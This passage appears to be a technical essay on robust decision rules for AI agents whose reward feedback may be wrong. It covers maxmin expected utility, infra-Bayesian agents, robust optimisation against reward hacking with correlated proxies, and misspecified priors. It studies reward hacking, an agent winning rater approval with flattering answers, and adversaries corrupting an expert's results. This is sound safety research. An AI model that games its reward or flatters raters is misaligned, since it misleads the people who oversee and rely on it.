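*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) gives an example of how much can depend on a number that nobody has evidence for. A robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down a flight of stairs. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake is broken, and if they are fifteen feet high, ten are. Continuing the delivery is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 either way. Opening the box to count the broken ones reduces the payoff by 4,999, so checking is worth 5,001 if one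 is broken and −4,999 if ten are.

If the robot thinks the two heights equally likely, checking is best by one unit. If it puts the chance of the higher stairs at 51%, it should go back, and at 49% it should carry on. The robot has no evidence for choosing one of these numbers over another, and Halpern and Leung object that having no idea which hypothesis is true differs from believing that both are equally likely. A Bayesian can reply that the choice hardly matters near a tie, since the expected values at 51% are only 200 units apart, but the actual outcomes can be 10,000 units apart.

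The best-known illustration comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). In the version that the teaching site EconPort describes, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People first choose between winning $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning $100 if it is black, and many choose red. They then choose between winning if it is red or yellow and winning if it is black or yellow, and many choose black or yellow.

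No single probability distribution fits both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, because yellow wins under both of its bets. Together, the choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay if the ball is yellow, and both bets in a pair pay the same in that case.

Maxmin expected utility does fit, if the set of priors contains every possible mix of black and yellow.

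| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In each pair, people choose the bet with the higher figure in the middle column. A regret-minimising agent would have no reason to switch colours between the pairs, just as the insurance payment gave it no reason to change its choice.

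Ellsberg wrote that many reasonable people tend not to follow Savage's axioms in such cases and don't wish to, and that their behaviour is deliberate and follows a simple rule. This is evidence that the choices aren't slips, but it doesn't prove they are right, and a convinced Bayesian will say they aren't. The attitude is easy to understand when the bets are on feedback. If one rater is known to be right two-thirds of the time and another is right somewhere between one-third of the time and always, an agent might well prefer the first, even though the middle of the second range is also two-thirds.

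### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which preferences amount to maxmin expected utility. In their setting an outcome can be a lottery with known odds, so an agent can mix two acts, for instance by tossing a fair coin to decide which one pays out. They assume the following:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive.
- Its preferences are continuous, so a small enough change in the odds doesn't reverse a strict preference.
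- If one act gives at least as good an outcome as another in every state of the world, the agent likes it at least as much.
- It strictly prefers some act to some other.
- If it is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one (uncertainty aversion).
- If it mixes two acts in the same proportion with an act whose outcome is the same in every state, their ranking doesn't change (certainty-independence).

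An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of priors. If the set is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its limits and all averages of its members, the preferences determine it uniquely.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom, which plays much the same role in this setting as the sure-thing principle does in Savage's. Independence says that mixing two acts with any third act leaves their ranking unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is constant, and the urn shows why. A bet on black and a bet on yellow both have a lowest chance of winning of 0, so a maxmin agent is indifferent between them. Suppose a fair coin toss is used to mix each with a bet on yellow. The yellow bet is unchanged, so its lowest chance is still 0. The black bet becomes a mixture that wins half the time whenever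 the ball isn't red, which gives a 1/3 chance whatever the urn contains. The agent now prefers the black mixture because it hedges, and this violates independence. Mixing with a constant act, such as a sure $50, can't provide a hedge because the act is worth the same under every prior.

According to Halpern and Leung, gamma-minimax regret keeps independence, provided that the agent mixes every available option with the same third act, but its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. Maxmin expected utility ranks two options the same way whatever else is available.

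The axioms still require the agent to rank every pair of acts, which is the most doubtful of the Bayesian requirements. They also don't help designers choose a set of priors, because the theorem derives the set from the agent's preferences, just as Savage's theorem derives a single prior.

### From one prior to all of them

Maxmin expected utility runs from Bayesian expected value, with one prior in the set, to maximin, with all of them. A standard way to build the sets in between is epsilon-contamination. The designers state their best guess, p₀, and a number ε between 0 and 1 for how far they distrust it. The set is then

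Γ = { (1 − ε) · p₀ + ε · q, for every possible distribution q }

The worst q puts all its weight on the option's worst state of the world, so the calculation is short:

lowest expected value = (1 − ε) · (expected value under p₀) + ε · (worst value)

The first row of the table gives the expected values of the three earlier options under a best guess of 0.1 for the probability of corruption. The last row gives their worst values.

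| ε | Follow the signal | Check first | Fall back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayes) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.45 | Follow |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.45 | Follow |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.45 | Check |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.45 | Fall back |
| 1 (maximin) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Fall back |

The agent switches from following to checking at an ε of about 0.37, and from checking to the default at about 0.81. The 28% to 70% range for Troffaes's coin is a set of the same kind, with a best guess of about 48% and an ε of 0.42.

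The possibility of a saboteur no longer stops the agent from checking when ε is small. Suppose the best guess is a 50% chance of corruption and no saboteur, which makes checking worth 0.55, following worth 0.50 and the default worth 0.45. A saboteur would make checking worth −1. With an ε of 0.01, the lowest expected value of checking is 0.99 × 0.55 − 0.01, or about 0.53, which still beats 0.495 for following. The agent stops checking only when ε exceeds about 0.05.

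An agent can hold a set of priors without choosing by worst-case expected value. Troffaes also discusses rules that return several acceptable options, such as every option that is best under at least one prior. In the coin example, that rule keeps three of the six bets, and shrinking the set of priors can remove bets from that list but not add any. An agent that has to act still needs a way to pick one, and worst-case expected value is one of several.

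### Training against every correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* defines the states of the world by a statistical property, whereas the examples so far listed them by hand. The designers have an observed reward and a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. They assume that the observed and true rewards have a correlation of r on the reference policy's behaviour. The agent then trains against the worst of the true reward functions consistent with that assumption. The set of priors contains every distribution over these functions, and the worst prior puts all its weight on one of them.

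The objective follows from some simple geometry. Rescale both rewards so that on the reference policy's behaviour they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. Call the observed reward P. Any true reward R with correlation r can then be written as

R = r · P + √(1 − r²) · N

where N is the part of the true reward that P carries no information about. N also averages 0, has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with P on the reference policy's behaviour. Otherwise it can be anything, so it is the adversary's to choose.

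1. For each state and action, let L be the new policy's visiting frequency divided by the reference policy's. The new policy's average true reward equals the reference policy's average of L · R.
2. The r · P part contributes r · E[P], where E[P] is the new policy's average observed reward. The adversary can't change this.
3. To do the most harm, the adversary makes N low where L is high. But N can't contain a constant or anything that resembles P, so it can exploit only the variation in L that P doesn't account for.
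4. The total variation in L is χ², the reference policy's average of (L − 1)². The part that P accounts for is E[P]². What remains has size √(χ² − E[P]²), and N can turn all of it into losses.

The agent therefore maximises

guaranteed true reward = r · E[P] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[P]²)

The reference policy scores 0. If the assumption about r is true and the new policy goes only where the reference policy sometimes goes, a score above 0 guarantees that training has improved on the reference policy.

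In a small example, the reference policy divides its time equally among four spots, where P is 1, 1, −1 and −1, and r is 0.6. A policy that splits its time equally between the two good spots has an E[P] of 1 and a χ² of 1, so it incurs no penalty and is guaranteed 0.6. A policy that spends all its time in one good spot has the same E[P] but a χ² of 3, so its guarantee is 0.6 − 0.8 × √2, or about −0.53. The adversary can make one good spot bad only by making the other better. Like the quantiliser, this agent does well to spread its time over high-scoring options, but it arrives at this policy by a worst-case calculation rather than a random draw.

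ORPO, an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues, similarly maximises the observed reward minus a multiple of √χ². It would penalise the policy that splits its time, although that policy's whole departure is in line with P. As the proxy worsens and r falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the weight of the penalty relative to the observed reward rises about twentyfold in the new method, but only slightly more than doubles in ORPO.

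Correlation on the reference policy's behaviour doesn't constrain the reward in states that policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there has no lower limit, and a strict worst-case agent would never enter them. In practice, a neural network estimates L by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. With too little training, it underestimates how unfamiliar a state is. In the paper's experiments, ORPO policies still entered states the reference policy never visits, and training the network for longer reduced this.

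### Results in five environments

The paper compares the methods in five simulations, each with a known flaw in the observed reward. In Traffic, cars merge onto a motorway, and the observed reward measures speed instead of commuting time. In Pandemic, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the observed reward leaves out political cost. In Glucose, the agent gives insulin, and the observed reward measures the patient's costs instead of the health risk. In Tomato, the agent waters plants on a grid where one square gives a false bonus. In the fifth simulation, a language model learns from a small reward model, while a model over 100 times larger supplies the "true" reward.

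In the table, 0 is the reference policy's average and the unit is its standard deviation. The worst-case figures leave out states that the reference policy never visited.

| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
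| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min training has the better worst case in all five environments, as expected, since that is what it optimises. ORPO has the higher true reward in three of them. That comparison favours ORPO, because its settings were chosen for the best true reward, which designers could not normally see, while max-min's r was chosen for the best worst case. In Pandemic, ORPO scored below the reference policy, which is the failure both methods are supposed to prevent.

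Every figure in the worst-case column is negative, and the reference policy would have scored 0. By the method's own standard, it would have been safer not to train at all. The agents did better than the reference policy in most cases because the true reward was much more favorable than the worst one.

Better evidence comes from a test in Traffic and Pandemic that drew 1,000 possible true rewards at random at each level of correlation. The max-min policies earned more on average than ORPO's and varied less over a wide range of correlations. But in Tomato, a version of ORPO with the longer-trained network had a better worst case than max-min, −1.1 against −1.4. Max-min entered unvisited states less often, but that would offset the gap only if those states could be worth less than about −13,500.

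A narrower set gives a stronger guarantee. One variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown, non-negative weights. Its worst case over such rewards was 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic, so it guaranteed an improvement as long as the list of features was complete. When the test used all the features of the true reward, including those missing from the observed reward, the worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

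The choice of r matters even more. The researchers tried nine values in each environment, and in Traffic the max-min policy earned less true reward than the reference policy at seven of them. Picking the r with the best worst case is also odd, because r is supposed to describe how good the observed reward is, and choosing the value that gives the best guarantee doesn't make that guarantee true.

### Infra-Bayesianism

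Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to address a different problem. The real world is too complicated for any agent to have an exact model of it among its hypotheses, so a Bayesian prior will usually give the truth zero probability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this kind.

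The basic object is an affine measure, which consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of them negative. If f gives the return for each history, the affine measure values it at

a(f) = λ · E_μ[f] + b

With a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.2, for example, an expected return of 0.6 becomes 0.5. A set Ψ of affine measures, subject to some conditions, is called an infradistribution. Its lower expectation is the smallest value that any member gives:

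lower expectation of f = min over a in Ψ of a(f)

The agent picks the policy with the highest lower expectation. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, this is maxmin expected utility over an ordinary set of priors. The scale and offset matter when the agent updates on evidence, because the offset preserves the value of histories that the evidence has ruled out.

The formalism is most useful for combining two kinds of uncertainty. When the agent has meaningful probabilities for its hypotheses, it averages over them in a classical mixture. When it doesn't, it puts all the hypotheses into one set and plans for the worst case among them. This is called a Knightian mixture, after the economist Frank Knight. In the three-option example, an agent that averages over intact and corrupt feedback with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 follows the signal, while an agent that plans for the worse of the two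 takes the safe default.

An agent can also nest one kind inside the other. Suppose nine sensors in ten are a new model that always works, and the rest are an old model that nobody knows anything about. The agent can average over the two models while assuming the worst about the old one. Following the signal is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, and checking is worth 0.67, so the agent follows. This is epsilon-contamination again, with ε = 0.1, and the agent is pessimistic only about the tenth of cases where it has no information.

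Aryal and colleagues first confirmed that their infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when its set has a single member. They then gave it two options whose chances of paying 1 could change at every step in an unknown and possibly hostile way. The chance was between 0.3 and 0.7 for option 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for option 2. The agent always took option 2, which pays at least 0.4 on average. A Bayesian agent certain that the chances were 0.7 and 0.4, for example, would take option 1 and could lose up to 0.5 per step compared with the better option, while the infra-Bayesian agent could lose at most 0.3.

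This is a weak test of the Bayesian rule, since Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen option 2. It does show that the agent can act on the ranges alone. If the aim is a low worst-case regret, taking option 1 three-eighths of the time does better, cutting the largest expected regret to about 0.19. The agent also never switches to option 1, however often that option gives the higher reward, because past results are no guide to a mechanism that may be hostile. It does learn in another experiment, where the odds stay fixed and one option may hide a trap. So far the agent handles only small problems in which its actions don't change its situation.

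### Is the set any less arbitrary than a prior?

A critic can say that using a set of priors only moves the difficulty, since designers who couldn't justify a prior of 0.1 now have to justify an ε or an r. Halpern and Leung object that a set "still places a sharp boundary" between the priors it admits and those it excludes. In the cupcake example, if the chance that any given cake is broken could be 0.001 or 0.01, why not something in between, or slightly more? Where the set's boundary lies can also change the agent's choice. In the three-option example, the agent follows its feedback when ε is 0.36 but checks when ε is 0.37.

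Halpern and Leung make the boundary of the set of priors less sharp by giving each prior a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplying its expected regret by that weight. In the cupcake example, unweighted regret favours checking, which has a largest regret of 4,999, against 10,000 for each of the other two options. If the hypothesis of ten broken cakes has a weight of 0.4, the largest regret of carrying on drops to 4,000, so the robot carries on. Other economists have done something similar for maxmin expected utility. But anyone who uses weights also has to justify them.

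A better reply is that using a set of priors requires a weaker assumption than using a single prior. "Between 0.1 and 0.5" is true in many situations where "0.3" is false. Designers also don't have to choose the set by intuition. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) uses one prior for whatever can be learned from the data and places no restriction on the rest, apart from known bounds. In one of its examples, a trial measures a treatment's effect on volunteers, and the effect on everyone else may differ from it by up to some amount k.

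The same method works for ratings. Suppose many ratings put a new behaviour 0.3 above the default, and the raters' bias could distort that comparison by up to k. If k is 0.2, the true advantage is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the agent should adopt the new behaviour. If k is 0.4, the advantage could be as low as −0.1, and a maxmin agent keeps the default. A prior on the measured advantage does little harm because enough ratings will correct it, but ratings carry no information about the bias, so they can't correct a prior on it. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues' approach therefore uses a set of priors for the bias. This division seems right to me, though someone still has to specify k.

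Outside evidence can sometimes supply such a number. The paper on correlated rewards suggests obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and calculating r from it. If about 100 independent checks gave a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.34 to 0.63, and cautious designers could train with 0.34. But the sample covers only what the reference policy already does, so the designers still have to decide how bad a reward to allow for in states that policy never visits.

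## What a wrong prior costs

A Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward can still do as badly as it is possible to do. Everitt and colleagues prove this for a class of worlds that ought to be easy. There are n risky states, meaning states outside the safe set. The agent can reach any of them in one step and stay there, high rewards are common, and at most two states are corrupt. Yet in some world of this class, the agent's average regret per step tends to

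1 − 1/n

With 100 risky states, that is 0.99. No agent could do worse, because every state in the class is worth at least 1/n.

### Swapping the favourite

After visiting every state, the agent settles in the one with the highest expected true reward given the readings. Everitt and colleagues then construct another world with the same readings. In this world, the state with the lowest reading has a true reward of 1, the state the agent chose has a true reward of 1/n, and all the other readings are correct. Only two states are corrupt, so the new world belongs to the class. The agent can't tell it from the first world, so it settles in the same state and earns 1/n per step, although it could have earned 1 in the state with the lowest reading.

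The table shows the construction for five states.

| State | Reading | True reward if the agent favours E | True reward if the agent favours D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The last column shows a Bayesian agent that distrusts perfect scores and so prefers the state that reads 0.8. It loses just as much, because there is also a world in which that reading is the false one. If an agent preferred the state with the lowest reading, no swap would be needed, since that reading could be right.

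The theorem requires a prior under which, in at least one world, a single state has a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others after the agent has seen every state. Some very even priors fail this condition because they leave several states tied. But Everitt and colleagues note that such priors are exceptional, with measure zero in the space of all priors.

The construction works against any agent that settles in one state by a fixed rule, including one that breaks ties by a fixed rule and one that chooses its state by maxmin expected utility. It doesn't work against a quantiliser, which chooses at random. With two corrupt states out of 100, a quantiliser's regret is at most about 0.26 per step.

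### A worst case, not an average

The figure of 0.99 is for the worst world in the class, which the agent may have good reason to think improbable, so the theorem doesn't show that Bayesian agents usually do badly. Suppose the 100 readings are evenly spaced, and the agent believes that two states picked at random are corrupt and that corrupt readings are no more likely to be high than sound ones. The state it picks then has a 2% chance of being corrupt, so it expects to lose at most 0.02 per step. The quantiliser would choose among states with an average reading of about 0.93, so it would lose about 0.07 per step even if nothing were corrupt.

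If the agent's beliefs about corruption are accurate, 0.02 is the figure that matters. But an agent that expected corruption to occur at random would have been badly wrong in the shower or the boat race, and it couldn't have discovered this from its readings, which are the same in both worlds.

Where the agent can learn the truth, a poor prior does less damage. Suppose that some policy has a regret of at most R in every world over a certain period. Its average regret under any prior is then at most R, and the average regret of a Bayesian agent, which minimises this quantity, can't be higher. If the prior gives the true world probability p, the agent's regret in that world contributes p times its size to the average, so

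regret in the true world ≤ R / p

With an R of 1,000 and a p of 1%, for example, the agent can lose at most 100,000. Everitt and colleagues use this argument to prove their result about cross-checked feedback, where R grows more slowly than the number of steps. In the class with swapped states, every policy's worst-case regret grows with the number of steps, so the bound doesn't help. The bound also gives no protection when p is 0.

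### When the truth is missing from the model

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so even if none of them is true, the agent can become almost certain of the one that fits the evidence least badly.

Statisticians measure the misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q(x) is the actual frequency of a reading x and h(x) is the probability that hypothesis h gives it, the divergence is

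D(q, h) = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / h(x) )

It is 0 when the hypothesis predicts the right frequencies and grows as the predictions get worse. After N independent readings, the odds between two hypotheses are roughly

posterior odds of h₁ over h₂ ≈ prior odds × exp( N · [D(q, h₂) − D(q, h₁)] )

The odds therefore move exponentially fast towards the nearer hypothesis, even if both are far from the truth.

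Suppose an agent thinks that raters approve of a good answer 80% of the time and of a bad one 30% of the time. Its answers are bad, but raters approve of 60% of them because they are flattering. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the actual approval rate to the predicted one is 0.105 for "good" and 0.192 for "bad". After 100 ratings, 60 of them approvals, the evidence favours "good" by about 6,200 to 1. An agent that started with a 1% probability that its answers were good would then think it more than 98% likely.

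"Good" doesn't fit these ratings well either. It predicts about 80 approvals, with a standard deviation of 4, so 60 is five standard deviations too few. The posterior odds don't reveal this misfit, but designers will notice it if they check the predictions. If the agent had also given a 0.1% prior probability to "bad but flattering, with 60% approval", and divided the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, the same ratings would have made "bad but flattering" about 70 times as likely as "good". But a hypothesis that the answers are good and the raters unusually strict could also predict 60%. Ratings can't distinguish that hypothesis from "bad but flattering", so their relative probability would depend on the prior.

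### A wrong model of the person

An agent can have the true reward function among its hypotheses and still go wrong, if it misunderstands how people produce their feedback. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study robots that infer what a person wants from what the person chooses. Their robot assumes that people usually pick better options:

P(choice c | reward function) = exp(β · value of c) / Σ exp(β · value of each available option)

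Here β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. To calculate the sum, the robot has to know which options the person considered. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

This kind of mistake can reverse the robot's conclusion. Suppose a person who dislikes lava can demonstrate only two routes, which cross three and four squares of lava, and chooses the route with three. The robot wrongly believes that the available routes had zero, one, two or three squares. If β is 1 and each square is worth either −1 or +1, the robot concludes by about 20 to 1 that the person likes lava. If it had known the real options, it would have concluded by about 2.7 to 1 that the person dislikes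 it.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids containing lava. The robot began with a uniform prior over a set of reward functions that included the true one. They grouped the errors by whether the best route was available to the person and by how the robot's assumed set of routes differed from the real one. Regret in the table is measured against a robot that knew the person's real options, so it can be negative.

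| Could the person choose the best route? | Routes the robot assumed | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Yes | All the real ones and others | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Yes | Some of the real ones and others | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| No | All the real ones and others | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| No | Some of the real ones and others | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was 0 in every group, so most of the errors didn't change how well the robot did. The mean in the last row is high because of a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. That group was the only one where the person's choice could be the worst of all the routes the robot considered, as in the lava example.

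The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards assuming too many options. But in their own test of a realistic bias, a robot that assumed too many options still learned a badly wrong reward function and had a regret of 0.666. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also allowed for one that avoided the lava altogether.

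### Experts who may not be experts

*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) shows how misplaced trust leads to the same failure. An agent has to find the best of several actions, and it can see an expert's results but not the expert's actions. These results can be very valuable if the expert always acts optimally. In one set of simulations with 500 possible worlds and 50 actions, seeing five of the expert's results was enough for the agent to avoid all regret from the start.

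An agent that assumes the expert behaves optimally has a misspecified model if the expert is fallible. Its posterior concentrates on the worlds in which optimal behaviour would look most like what the expert produced. If the expert makes only occasional mistakes, the best match is usually still the true world, and the agent learns more slowly. An adversary can do more harm by imitating the results of optimal behaviour in another world, chosen so that the agent will act badly. Above a certain share of false results, the agent ends up "confidently wrong", and its regret grows linearly with time.

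For instance, suppose the best action succeeds 90% of the time in the true world but would succeed only 50% of the time in a decoy world. An observed success rate below about 73% is closer to the decoy in Kullback–Leibler divergence. To push the rate that low, the adversary must replace about 42% of the results with results drawn from the decoy world. If it replaces more than that, additional data make the agent surer of the decoy, whereas with less corruption they bring the agent closer to the truth.

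To fix this, Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the agent joint beliefs about the world and about how often the expert takes each action. At each step, the agent learns from its own experience or the expert's, whichever it expects to be more informative about the best action. The researchers tested this with an expert who took the best action half the time and otherwise chose at random. In worlds where a real expert's results would have been very informative, the trusting agent had high and lasting regret. The agent that modelled the expert learned to rely on its own results instead.

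This is encouraging, but the agent also had sound rewards of its own, which an agent with a corrupt reward sensor may not have. The method also assumes that the expert's habits never change and that the expert can choose a bad action but can't produce false results the way the broken sensor in the shower does.

### The trap bandit

A prior can include the truth and still give it far too little probability, and Aryal and colleagues measured the harm this does. Their agents repeatedly choose between two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agents don't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only payoffs. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000.

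The two Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. One is greedy, always choosing the arm with the higher expected reward, and the other uses Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better, but not to whether the world is safe or risky, and plans for the worse of those two cases. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

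| Share of worlds that are risky | Prior on risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 (9.6–9.6) | 144.0 (96.5–183.4) |
| 99% | 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.040 | 9.6 (9.6–9.6) | 144.0 (96.5–183.4) |
| 99% | 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.650 | 609.6 (508.8–739.2) | 960.0 (950.4–960.0) |
| 99% | 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.075 | 28.8 (28.8–38.4) | 124.8 (96.0–154.6) |
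| 99% | 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.645 | 595.2 (499.2–739.2) | 950.4 (940.8–950.4) |
| 1% | none | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 (39.6–39.6) | 40.0 (40.0–40.0) |
| 1% | 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.015 | 0.4 (0.4–0.4) | 4.8 (2.8–6.4) |
| 1% | 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.015 | 1.6 (1.2–1.6) | 6.8 (4.4–7.6) |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the greedy Bayesian with the right prior, while the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior had a median regret more than 60 times as high. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had about 100 times the regret of the greedy Bayesian.

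The regrets also show the chance of a catastrophe, c, because they count the average loss from each pull, whether or not the trap went off. The trap arm is worth 0.7 − 1,000c per pull and the other arm 0.3, so each pull of the trap adds 1,000c − 0.4 to the regret. The smallest regret in the risky rows is 9.6, and the others are multiples of 9.6 or, for one median, halfway between two multiples. This implies that one pull adds 9.6, which makes c 0.01. The highest regret, 960, is then 100 pulls of the trap, the length of a run.

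In the median run, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trap arm once, and the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it about 63 times. That Bayesian typically kept pulling until a catastrophe showed that the world was risky. An arm with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull causes at least one in 100 pulls about 63% of the time, close to the reported rate of 65%. Before the first catastrophe, the agent learns little, because 50 safe pulls lower the probability it assigns to a risky world only from 1% to 0.6%.

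The Bayesian didn't need an accurate prior to avoid this. If r is the probability that the world is risky and the agent knows which arm is better, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10r on average and the other 0.3. The better arm is the right choice only if

0.7 − 10r > 0.3, or r < 0.04

A prior of 5% would therefore have kept the agent away from an arm it knew was better, even though the true figure was 99%. The same threshold applies to a greedy agent's best guess while it is still unsure which arm is better.

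With a prior well above 4%, the Bayesian would also have had about as much regret in mostly safe worlds as the infra-Bayesian agent had because of its caution. In those worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6 out of a possible 40, because it used what it learned about the arms to choose the worse one 99 times out of 100.

The wrong prior looks so much worse than excessive caution in this experiment because the catastrophe is so large. If the trap brought −100 instead of −1,000, the threshold would rise from 4% to 40%, and the agent would lose only 0.6 with each pull of the trap, compared with 0.4 for avoiding the better arm in a safe world. The infra-Bayesian agent would still avoid the trap arm, as it does whenever that arm's average in a risky world is below 0.3.

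This experiment is good evidence that a Bayesian agent can suffer badly from dismissing a serious risk, and that a worst-case rule over the right two hypotheses prevents this. But both kinds of agent had the safe and the risky world among their hypotheses, so the experiment doesn't test infra-Bayesianism on its intended use, worlds too complicated for any agent to model. It also doesn't show what either agent would do if its hypotheses didn't include the trap.

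### Training against the worst prior

With exact inference, as Murphy notes, the prior alone determines which algorithm is optimal for a Bayesian. Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for policies that would do well whatever the right prior turned out to be. They also give a direct measure of what a wrong prior costs. If worlds really occur with probabilities β but the agent uses the prior β₀, the cost is

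best expected value under β − expected value under β of the policy that is best for β₀

In the example with three options, an agent with a 0.1 prior probability of corruption follows its feedback. If the real probability is 0.3, following is still best, so the wrong prior loses the agent nothing. If it is 0.6, following brings 0.40 on average while checking would bring 0.52, so the wrong prior reduces the agent's average payoff by 0.12. The agent's total expected regret is 0.27, but the other 0.15 comes from not knowing whether the feedback is corrupt and would remain even with a correct prior.

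Buening and colleagues look for the agent's best policy in the game against Nature, where Nature picks the least favourable prior. They measure success by regret because, if Nature minimised the agent's reward, it might pick a prior under which every reward is 0. The game has a solution when there are finitely many worlds and the agent may randomise. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) describes how Lattimore and Szepesvári had used the same kind of result in a related problem to derive a bound on worst-case regret from bounds on Bayesian regret.

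Even with the least favourable prior, an ordinary Bayesian agent can do much worse than the minimax policy. Consider a single pull in the trap bandit by an agent that knows which arm is better. The least favourable prior gives a risky world a probability of 4%, which makes the two arms equally good on average. A Bayesian with this prior might therefore always take the trap arm and lose 9.6 per pull if the world is risky. The minimax policy takes that arm only 4% of the time and has an expected regret of 0.384 in either world. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) makes the same distinction for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The best response to a fixed prior is guaranteed to be optimal only for that prior, whereas the maximin policy does at least as well under any other prior as under its worst one.

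Buening and colleagues find such policies by starting with a prior and a policy and adjusting them in turn. They draw worlds from the current prior, change the policy to lower its regret in those worlds, and change the prior to raise that regret. For small problems they also have a more exact method, which repeatedly discards priors that can't be the least favourable.

They then compared the results with those from the usual uniform prior. For two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out, the least favourable prior depended on how much the agent valued later rewards. When each reward counted for 90% of the one before it, that prior was close to uniform but gave somewhat more weight to chances near 0 and 1. In five sets of 16 randomly generated worlds, the minimax policy had clearly lower worst-case regret than the best policy for the uniform prior. The method comes close to guaranteeing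 this result, since it minimises worst-case regret.

A harder test had infinitely many possible worlds, each with five states and two actions, and runs of 1,000 steps. No theorem guarantees that the method finds the minimax policy in this setting. Buening and colleagues evaluated three policies under six priors: the one the method produced, and the best responses they had found to the uniform prior and to the least favourable prior. The method's policy was the most robust across all six.

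The agent's feedback was sound in all these experiments. The game can also include worlds with corrupt feedback, because regret is still defined by true reward. But to train an agent this way, designers would need simulated worlds whose true reward they know, and the least favourable prior could cover only the kinds of corruption they had thought to simulate.

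## When caution throws away good feedback

Worst-case rules protect an agent whose prior gives too little weight to a real danger, but they can also make the agent reject correct feedback. The infra-Bayesian agent did this in safe worlds, where it chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The size of the loss depends on the rule, and it is easiest to calculate when the error in the feedback has a known limit.

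### An error of limited size

Suppose raters approve of 60% of answers written in a new style and 40% of answers in the default style, so the new style's measured advantage is m = 0.2. Up to a quarter of the ratings of each style may be false, and the false ratings may all favor the same style. Each approval rate could then be off by 0.25, and the difference between them by k = 0.5. The new style's true advantage, u, is therefore between m − k = −0.3 and m + k = 0.7, however many such ratings the agent collects.

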